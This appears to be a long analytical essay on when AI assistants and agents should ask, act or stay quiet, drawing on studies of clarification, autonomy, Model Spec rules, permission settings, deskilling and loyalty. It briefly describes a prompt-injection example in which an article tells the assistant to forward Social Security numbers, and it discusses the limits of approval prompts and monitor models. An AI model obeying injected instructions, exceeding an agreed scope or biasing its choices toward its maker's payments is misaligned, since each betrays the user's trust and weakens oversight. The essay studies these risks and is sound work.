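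Suchman compared a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain because the traveler can look around. She also argued that people understand each other by noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they talk, not by reliably recognizing each other's intentions. A lecturer who sees wrinkled brows, for example, explains the point again. A computer of the time had far less evidence to work from. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded second edition of the work, Suchman explained that the copier could register only actions that changed its own state. She maintained that her original argument held equally well two decades later.

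The best-known reply is Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993). Suchman had written that a canoeist abandons the plan once in the rapids and relies on skill. Vera and Simon answered that a good plan is a strategy that responds to events as they happen, so a canoeist's plan includes ways to recover after drifting off course. They also denied that theories of limited rationality assume a fixed list of alternatives, and pointed to programs that revised their own description of a problem as they worked on it.

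This is a strong defense of planning, because it shows that a program could add new goals to its list and update its probabilities as the user works. It does less to answer the point about goals, because the canoeist knows from the start that the aim is to get down the river safely.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, tried to train language models to help people whose wishes are still vague. In their example, a user wants an essay with a "unique" tone. Asking what kind of tone doesn't help, because the user doesn't know yet. Seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant helps the user realize they want something restrained but personal. The researchers built simulated users with a tree of preferences that became more specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A simulated user could ask for something specific only after the model had shown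 it or asked about it directly, and the model earned a reward for each preference it brought out.

When the researchers instructed an untrained Llama model to help simulated users discover what they wanted in a drawing, its discovery score fell from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mainly asked questions the users couldn't answer. The simulation built in that inability, so the drop is weak evidence about people. But if people can't answer such questions either, asking them would have almost no value under Horvitz's rule, even when the program is very unsure, because a question's value depends on getting an answer.

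Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for one that had only been instructed to help with discovery. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The comments are more informative, as some people felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

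Showing options solves part of the problem. A program can estimate how likely each option is to help the user decide, and use expected utility to choose which to show. But this works only if the user already has a preference in some form. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled people discovering what they want, not people forming preferences based on what the assistant happens to show them. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine change of mind, which fits both accounts, since someone who forms a preference based on the first appealing option has no reason to reverse it.

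If people do construct their preferences in this way, the rule has a deeper problem, because it compares actions by how well they serve the user's utilities, and those actions help determine what the utilities will be. A user who sees three layouts for a budget report may be happy with the second, but might have been just as happy with something quite different if the assistant had offered three others. The user's satisfaction therefore can't show which options the assistant should have offered. An assistant could even score well by steering people toward whatever is easiest for it to provide.

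The rule can also fail when neither the user nor the assistant has thought of something important. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that mixed-initiative systems regulate how to proceed within a task but rarely check whether the task leaves something out. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to a conference, and the assistant is unsure about the dates and the seat. It can calculate the value of asking about either. But if its model of the task doesn't include passports, it will never ask whether the user's has expired, even if it is well calibrated about everything it does consider.

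A designer could reserve some probability for "something else", but the program would have no basis for choosing a question about it or estimating how bad it might be. Kaur and colleagues instead recommend that an assistant keep its actions reversible when its understanding is weak and hold back when something unexpected turns up. For the flight, this might mean holding a reservation before paying for it. For Ana's message, it favors a draft that the user can read and delete, and reading it may also help them realize that they don't want a meeting. But Kaur and colleagues do not explain how an assistant would judge its own understanding, and one that has overlooked the passport has no obvious reason to be cautious.

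## How do today's assistants settle what to do without asking?

The model, the company that built it and the user all help determine what today's assistants do without asking. The model assesses whether a request is clear enough to start on. The company trains the model to do this, writes rules about when to check in, and decides which permission settings to offer. The user picks a setting and can interrupt. None of this is very reliable yet. Most of the agents that researchers tested in 2025 guessed when a request left out information, and people who have to approve every action approve nearly all of them.

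### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can't ask about a gap in its instructions unless it notices the gap. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice such gaps, using 500 real problem reports from 12 software projects. Human reviewers had judged the reports detailed enough to work from. An agent succeeded if its code changes passed the project's tests.

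The researchers had a language model shorten each report, mostly by dropping code snippets and error messages. The same model then played the user, using the full report and the names of the files that needed changing. It replied that it didn't have the information if a question went beyond that.

In the first experiment, the agents had to ask questions, because otherwise they usually went ahead without asking. All six models solved significantly more problems from the short reports when they asked than when they could not, with gains of up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking did not make the agents faster; Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it could not.

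In the second experiment, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask questions. Each received either a full report or a short one, chosen at random. The agents were told either that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral instruction) or that asking was critical to success (the strong one).

| Model | Neutral: asked when details were missing | Neutral: asked when nothing was missing | Strong: asked when details were missing | Strong: asked when nothing was missing |
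|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. It lowered the threshold for asking, but Llama still couldn't tell a complete report from an incomplete one. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to and less often when it didn't, so the instruction seems to have made it check the report more carefully.

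For several of these models, the threshold depended heavily on one sentence in the instructions, which the application developer usually writes. But developers can't rely on its effect, since the strong instruction made DeepSeek-V2 ask much less and nothing made Qwen 3 Coder ask at all. Qwen solved coding problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will detect missing information.

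Half of the reports in this experiment were incomplete. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests lacked something important, Claude Sonnet 4 under the neutral instruction would ask questions about 56 of those 100 and 72 of the 900 complete ones. Fewer than half of its questions (56 out of 128) would be necessary. Under the strong instruction, about three-quarters would be. As with LookOut's classifier, a system that seems well tuned when tested on an even mix can bother users much more in ordinary use.

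The agents also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked about four questions whose answers weren't in it, such as how the program should behave. Qwen, when it had to ask, asked six questions and learned only slightly more. It sometimes asked which file to change, then searched the code for the file even after getting an answer. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know. Both kinds of question add almost no expected utility, because the agent either can find the answer itself or won't get one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success most and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

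The gains from asking would probably be smaller in everyday work. The language model cut more from the reports than people leave out of vague ones, so the agents had more to learn by asking. The simulated user also answered patiently every time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably do better, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with Claude Sonnet 3.5 under the neutral instruction.

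The experiments don't show whether the models' confidence is well calibrated, because the researchers recorded whether each agent asked, not how sure it was. An agent that never asks may be too confident in its guesses, or it may have learned in training that tasks end with finished code rather than a question. Improving its probability estimates would help only in the first case.

### Who stops whom in practice

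Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautioned that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The caution is justified, since a model could ask more on complex tasks just because they contain more decisions, without being able to predict which ones it is likely to get wrong. A proper test would have the model continue where it would have asked, and check whether it made more mistakes there than elsewhere.

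Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to get diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to ask for a missing password or other access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%).

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or correct something (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases, Claude presumably should have asked and didn't. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Only 5% came from users who had changed their requirements, which is less than one might expect from Suchman's argument that people work out their goals as they go. But users who change their minds can also wait until Claude has finished before giving a new instruction, which would not count as an interruption. Claude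 itself sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check the categories.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off, and more experienced users do so more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

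Anthropic concluded that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' first study similarly wanted neither a check at every step nor a single check at the end.

The figures have other possible explanations, however. The comparison included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. If turns last longer when Claude doesn't have to wait for approval, users also have more time to interrupt each one, so the rate of interruptions per turn could rise even if people were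 no more watchful.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed to it as well as better models. Anthropic's own staff also stepped in less often, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Most work was still closely supervised, if only because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

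Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. There was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Calculations of how far apart to space confirmations suggest that approving every step of a long task is impractical. But with less involvement in complex tasks, people supervise individual actions least where a mistake can affect the most later steps.

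Claude judged that only 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still about 8,000 in a million, though some were probably tests or simulations. Nearly half of all the actions came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. This fits Kay's forecast that agents would spread fastest where mistakes are easy to undo, but the irreversible share may rise as agents move into medicine or finance.

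### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or sharing data), and when it must stop and ask.

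In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to plan a business trip to London and book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant replies that it will look for non-stop flights, reserve a hotel near Canary Wharf for three nights, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. It asks once whether this is right, and can then make the bookings without further questions. Under Horvitz's rule, the assistant would consider each booking separately, whereas OpenAI's approach settles many of the decisions in one exchange, when the user is already paying attention.

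The user sets the limits by approving the list, but the assistant drafts it. A user who hadn't thought about a budget may well accept $4,000 because that figure was already in the draft.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must not go beyond it, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If the only good hotel would bring the total to $4,100, the agent has to come back and ask. Ferreira argued for this kind of limit, in which a lack of permission rules out an action however useful it would be. Similarly, an assistant helping someone who is having trouble with a colleague may suggest ways to raise the problem, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

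The rules for unclear requests are more flexible. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. When an agent is taking real actions and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI tells it to keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low. This is close to an expected-utility rule without numbers. OpenAI doesn't define how unclear a goal has to be for the rule to apply, so the model has to judge.

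OpenAI also wants the agent to look for a safer way to do the task before it asks for permission. In one example, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply proposes showing the user the list of newsletters first and archiving the old emails instead of deleting them. Archiving an email, like opening a calendar window, is easy to undo, so the agent needs less certainty before doing it and can ask fewer questions.

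OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values, not just their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants.

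The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and regretted a change to the rules on side effects. These rules used to be at the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI could override. They are now user-level defaults, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz notes that this may make little practical difference, given what users could already do. For instance, they could already agree to a scope that included deleting files. But the change makes it clearer that OpenAI sets the default threshold and that users can choose a bolder assistant.

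The new Spec also limits what a model may do with its guesses about a person. A model might predict, for example, that a user will regret sending an angry email. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it can raise this and help the user think it over, but it must not act as though the user had already changed their mind. This partly answers the worry that people form their goals as they go, because the user still makes the decision. However, the model may use its guesses to choose what to bring up, and that choice can also influence the decision.

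OpenAI expects its models to fill in small details, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that do so on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. These two aims conflict when a missing detail is itself a decision the user would want to make, such as which colleagues to invite to a meeting.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. A rule such as "never exceed the agreed budget" is easy for a user to understand and for the company to test. A model that relies more on good judgment may do better in cases that no rule covers, but it is harder for users to predict, so Shneiderman would presumably have preferred the rule.

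The two companies seem closer on when an assistant should ask the user. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and argues that people can oversee it effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. OpenAI also considers it impractical to confirm every step.

Written rules, including a scope agreed with the user, protect the user only to the extent that training gets the model to follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

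### Permission settings, and why people stop reading

Permission settings differ from written rules because the software around the model enforces them. If an agent needs approval to delete a file, the software waits for it, regardless of the model's confidence that the deletion is right. Claude Code originally had three settings, according to gu-log (2026), which summarizes a post by Anthropic's engineers. By March 2026 Anthropic had added a fourth, auto mode.

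| Setting | What the agent can do without asking the user | What checks the individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Nothing | The user |
| Sandbox | Whatever its isolated environment allows | Limits that someone has configured in advance |
| Auto mode | Actions that a second AI model approves | The second model |
| Skip permissions | Everything | Nothing |

The user chooses the setting and, with manual approval, also decides whether to allow each action. A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes can't do much damage. But someone has to configure each new capability, and giving an agent access to the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic made the risk of the last setting clear by naming it "dangerously-skip-permissions".

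Users approved 93% of the requests, so manual approval may be less safe than it sounds. gu-log calls the approvals instant and describes the result as "security theater". Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* repeats the figure but cites the interruption data as evidence that people still supervise their agents.

The approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 93% of an agent's proposals are good, a perfectly attentive user will approve 93% of them. How quickly people approve is better evidence, since nobody can assess a complicated command in half a second. The best measure would be the share of harmful proposals that people approve. A company could estimate it by mixing harmless imitations of harmful proposals with the agent's real proposals.

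People will probably stop reading requests for approval, because reading each one takes effort and matters only in the few cases where the answer should be no. Users also learn from each harmless request that the next one will probably be harmless. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to make an agent's scope too narrow, since asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything.

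This is a problem for Horvitz's rule, which values each question separately. Users answer less carefully when they are asked more questions, so each extra question makes the others less valuable. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of which the user would want to stop. If it asks about all 100, and the user reads only 30% of the requests properly, the user will catch 0.6 of the bad actions on average. Now suppose it asks only about the ten that seem riskiest. If each bad action has an 80% chance of being among them, and the user reads 90% of the requests properly, the user will catch an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.44. In this invented example, the user catches more than twice as many bad actions when the agent asks a tenth as often.

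This depends on how well the agent picks out the risky actions. If each bad action had only a 30% chance of being on the short list, the user would catch an average of 0.54 bad actions, slightly fewer than by skimming all 100 actions.

The off-switch game implies that an agent gains nothing by deferring to someone who approves everything, though the agent may still appear to be under human control.

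Auto mode has a second model approve or reject requests in place of the user. Unlike a person, who may get bored, the model can examine the hundredth action as closely as the first. The user decides whether to turn auto mode on, but Anthropic largely determines how cautious it is, because Anthropic builds the approval system. The second model can use only the information it is given about the user's wishes, so it can't protect an old folder that the user has decided to keep but hasn't mentioned.

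The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he also noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. How worrying that is depends on how the cases were chosen and how much damage the actions would have done. For example, a filter that misses 11% of careless file deletions is much more useful to someone who has backups.

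Willison worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document that it will read. The rule for choosing between acting, asking and waiting doesn't easily cover this threat, because it is meant for an agent that is unsure what its user wants, and an agent following someone else's instructions may be wrong about that without being unsure.

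In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, point out the odd instruction and refuse to act on it unless the user asks again. Asking for confirmation makes sense here because the request is rare, the possible harm is serious and the user can easily answer. The user might not read the same confirmation if it came after 50 requests for permission to open ordinary files.

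### Assistants that start by themselves

An assistant can begin work without a new request only if something other than the user triggers it. The simplest trigger is a clock. Someone who schedules a summary of the day's meetings for seven every morning has requested the service and chosen the time, and can cancel it. The assistant takes the initiative only in the narrow sense that it starts each morning without being asked again.

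A second kind of trigger is an event, such as the arrival of Ana's email. A third is a heartbeat, which wakes the assistant at intervals to check for anything worth doing. Some systems also let the software choose the intervals. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source library that decides how long to sleep and, after waking, whether to send a message. A new message from the user wakes it early.

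People already use agents in these ways. Anthropic grouped similar actions taken by agents built on its models and had Claude rate each group's autonomy and risk from 1 to 10.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems were working, at each heartbeat | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders to participants | 7.6 | 1.7 |
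| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Most of these are tasks where a mistake does little harm, and Maes had wanted agents to start with such tasks. Trading seems to be an exception, and its risk rating of 2.2 looks low for an agent that could lose its owner's savings. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and the ratings are averages of scores Claude gave without seeing how much money was involved.

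An assistant that wakes more often needs a higher threshold for speaking. If it wakes every half hour from eight in the morning to ten at night, it has 28 chances a day to send a message. If it has nothing useful to say all week but wrongly speaks 5% of the time, its user will get about ten pointless messages. With the same error rate, an assistant that wakes once a day would send about one every three weeks. A designer who tests only single decisions could easily miss this difference.

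Yang proposes a design for assistants that contact people over days or weeks, such as tutors and companions. It addresses a problem LookOut didn't have: the reason for a message can disappear while the message is waiting. In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the assistant plans to wish them luck in the morning. If the user later says the interview is off, an ordinary timer would still send the message.

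Yang's system keeps its planned messages in a queue and re-evaluates each one against the latest conversation before sending it. It can also schedule a time to decide whether to send a message and what it should say. This is better for a follow-up several days away, when the situation may well have changed.

Yang divides control among the model, ordinary software and the user. The model determines whether a message is relevant and how to word it, while software with fixed rules controls the timing and sends the message. The user's authorization, quiet hours and a limit on the number of messages come from outside the model, so it can't override them. The user must also be able to see the assistant's planned actions and cancel them.

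Yang worries that an assistant that keeps choosing silence might never speak again, so the design can include a maximum period of silence, which weakens this restraint. Once that period has passed, the assistant has to send something at its next opportunity, unless the outside rules forbid it. Horvitz's bounded deferral also has a time limit, but it delivers a message that already exists. A limit on silence makes the assistant produce a new message, even if it has just judged that saying nothing would be best. Such a limit may suit a language tutor whose student wants a nudge. In most other assistants it would produce unrequested messages that don't help, so users should be the ones to turn it on.

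It makes sense for an assistant to ask for confirmation before it spends money. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) cover an assistant called dot, to which users can give a payment card. Users approve a purchase beforehand, but the notes warn that this approval doesn't confirm the order, and advise users to check for the merchant's own confirmation after checkout.

Stopping such an assistant is harder than closing a calendar window, because the user may not know it is running. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec therefore required every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant has to stop until the user confirms a new scope. A short timer produces more confirmations for people to approve without reading, while a long one lets a forgotten agent run longer. If the assistant has passed work to other agents, a request to stop has to reach all of them too.

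## What does delegation cost the user in skill, responsibility and loyalty?

Even an assistant that always correctly predicted what its user wanted could leave the user less skilled, make it unclear who is responsible for its actions, or serve its maker's interests over the user's. Critics of agents raised all three objections in the 1990s.

The evidence is strongest on skill. People learn less in the short term when an AI does a task for them, but they seem to lose little when they ask it for explanations. It is still unclear how much skill people lose over years. Whether it is fair to hold users responsible for an agent's mistakes depends on whether they could have caught them. An agent's loyalty depends partly on who pays its maker.

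### Skill and the car mechanic

In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued that people make themselves dumber so that their agents will look smart. In his view, they defer to a program because it is supposed to be clever, start to think of it as a person, and then limit themselves, without noticing, to what fits its model of them. His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners he thought contorted themselves to take simple notes.

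In the January 1997 debate, Maes answered a narrower charge, that people don't learn what they delegate. She admitted this was partly true, since she won't learn about cars if she never fixes her own. But she said this was no problem as long as she could call a mechanic, and that she wanted to learn about other things instead (Shneiderman and Maes).

That is a good reply about cars, because Maes doesn't want to learn to repair them, mechanics are easy to find, and she can usually tell whether her car runs. The reply is less convincing for a student who is trying to learn, or for someone who needs the skill to check the agent's work.

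Maes later co-wrote *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people lose by delegating their writing. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while sensors on their heads recorded the brain's electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who gave up ChatGPT still showed less connectivity than people who had worked without tools from the start.

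*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is weak evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone's abilities. People find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily better, and that the study could not show long-term effects. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that such a study needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also pointed out that the search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as the group with no tools, so relying on an outside tool did not in itself impair recall.

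Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half the programmers had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but it was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter.

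The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
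| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and were no slower than the average AI user. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

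Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

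Part of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

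In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used it. The assistant can't have improved the scores of people who didn't use it, so that group was probably more able or more motivated from the start. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had just three easy problems and could have missed a difference in ability.

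In all of these experiments, people could choose whether to ask for an answer or an explanation. They lose that choice when an assistant presents a finished answer unprompted. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people used AI more often when it was easier to access, and that those who requested help did worse once it was no longer available. Unrequested help takes no effort to obtain, so it may be worse for learning, though the experiment didn't test this.

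Colonoscopy provides evidence about unrequested help in real work, because some clinics use software that flags possible polyps while the doctor is looking for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of doctors who began using such software routinely. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before routine use began. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop.

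A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of the software. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods.

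The Norwegian trial also gives some reason to doubt that the Polish loss is typical in size. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) fell by about 27%. The Norwegian margins of error run from a 24% fall to a 12% rise for experienced doctors, and from a 21% fall to a 34% rise for the others. A smaller loss is still possible, and the two studies counted different growths. The doctors kept searching for polyps themselves while the software was on, so they got more practice than a programmer whose agent returns finished code.

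Short experiments can show that people learned less in one session, but not whether they catch up later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task, and Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes. *PAUSE (2026)* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. The analysis found that after ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on the kinds of problem AI can do, and students later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained.

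Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The results suggest that contests banning AI admit people who use it to supplement practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing. Neither study assigned AI use at random, so other changes over the period could explain part of the results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, which seems fair.

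Lanier's broader charge, that people limit themselves to suit the agent, is harder to test. *PAUSE* also describes a study of novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney. Their designs varied less than those made with image search or no aid, and they often copied elements from the AI's pictures. The study shows that a tool can narrow what people produce, but not that people change their tastes to suit a program's model of them.

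### Who answers for what an agent does

Maes's mechanic also bears on the dispute about responsibility. Shneiderman said the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermined human responsibility. He could point to many press articles that blamed the computer for failures caused by a programmer or an operator. He was also disturbed that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

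Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, since the software runs on their behalf and they have chosen to delegate to it. But she didn't see why this problem was specific to agents, as opposed to software in general.

This fits poorly with her defense of delegation. If a mechanic leaves the brakes loose, most people blame the garage, because the customer couldn't have been expected to check. By the same reasoning, an agent's maker should answer for mistakes that the user could not realistically have caught. The user would still answer for the choice to delegate and for any instructions or warnings they ignored.

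When an agent told to tidy a folder deletes the wrong file, the user may never have seen that file, whereas in a direct-manipulation interface they would have selected it themselves. With an agent, the user's responsibility rests on supervision, which takes skill and attention. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group fell furthest behind the other group on questions about finding bugs, a skill that people need to supervise a coding agent. Users also become less attentive when an agent keeps asking for approval.

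Doctors face a similar problem. According to Sánchez, an identifiable, licensed person is accountable for unaided clinical reasoning, while algorithmic support spreads accountability across developers, the organizations that deploy it and its users. In one trial Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained to use AI. Always holding the doctor responsible would make it clear whom to blame, but it would not make the doctor better at spotting the error.

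Shneiderman later proposed a way to keep people responsible without giving up automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treated automation and human control as separate dimensions, whereas engineers had often ranked systems on a single scale from full human control to full computer control. A piano has high human control and little automation, while an airbag has high automation and almost no human control because it has to act faster than a person can. For most other systems, he wanted designers to aim for high levels of both.

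A phone camera is one of Shneiderman's examples of a system with both automation and user control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user composes the picture, previews the result and decides when to press the button. The preview also avoids the problem Wexelblat had with the autofocus camera in Atlanta. Shneiderman also wanted systems to keep records like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could work out what had gone wrong.

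The framework is a useful correction to the single scale, but it works best when a task divides neatly. The camera, for example, combines high automation of focusing with high human control over composition. A single decision, such as whom to invite to a meeting, still involves the old trade-off because either the user or the agent makes it. The framework encourages designers to look for a good way to divide the work, but it doesn't show them where to divide it.

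Delegation can also make the user's control look greater than it is. A user who approves every request without reading it has very little control, even if the agent seems to combine high automation with high control because it asks permission for every action.

### Whose utility?

In 1995, Maes told *Wired* that she hoped people would feel confident that agents were "always looking to help the user", according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. But Lanier wrote that if consumers saw the world through an agent's eyes, advertising would become the art of controlling agents, "through bribing, hacking, whatever".

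In *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies" that learned how agents worked in order to attract them, while ordinary people without this knowledge would become invisible. For instance, a small hotel might suit a traveler perfectly but never reach them because a large chain had learned what the traveler's software agent looks for. Lanier was especially worried about agents that shopped for medicine or a child's education.

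Prompt injection is a present-day version of the hacking Lanier feared. But an agent's maker doesn't need to hack it, because the maker decides what it optimizes. Horvitz's rule for when an agent should act counts only the user's utilities, and adding a small payment to the maker is enough to change the result.

Suppose an assistant can either suggest a restaurant or stay quiet. As in the calendar example, a wanted suggestion improves on silence by B = 0.7 and an unwanted one is worse than silence by H = 0.7, so the assistant should speak when the probability that the user wants the suggestion is above 0.5. Now suppose the restaurant pays for each suggestion, and the assistant counts the payment as worth m on the same scale. The threshold becomes

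p* = (H − m) / (H + B)

If m is 0.35, the threshold falls to 0.25, so the assistant will interrupt even when there is only a 30% chance that the user wants the suggestion. If m is more than 0.7, it will make the suggestion every time.

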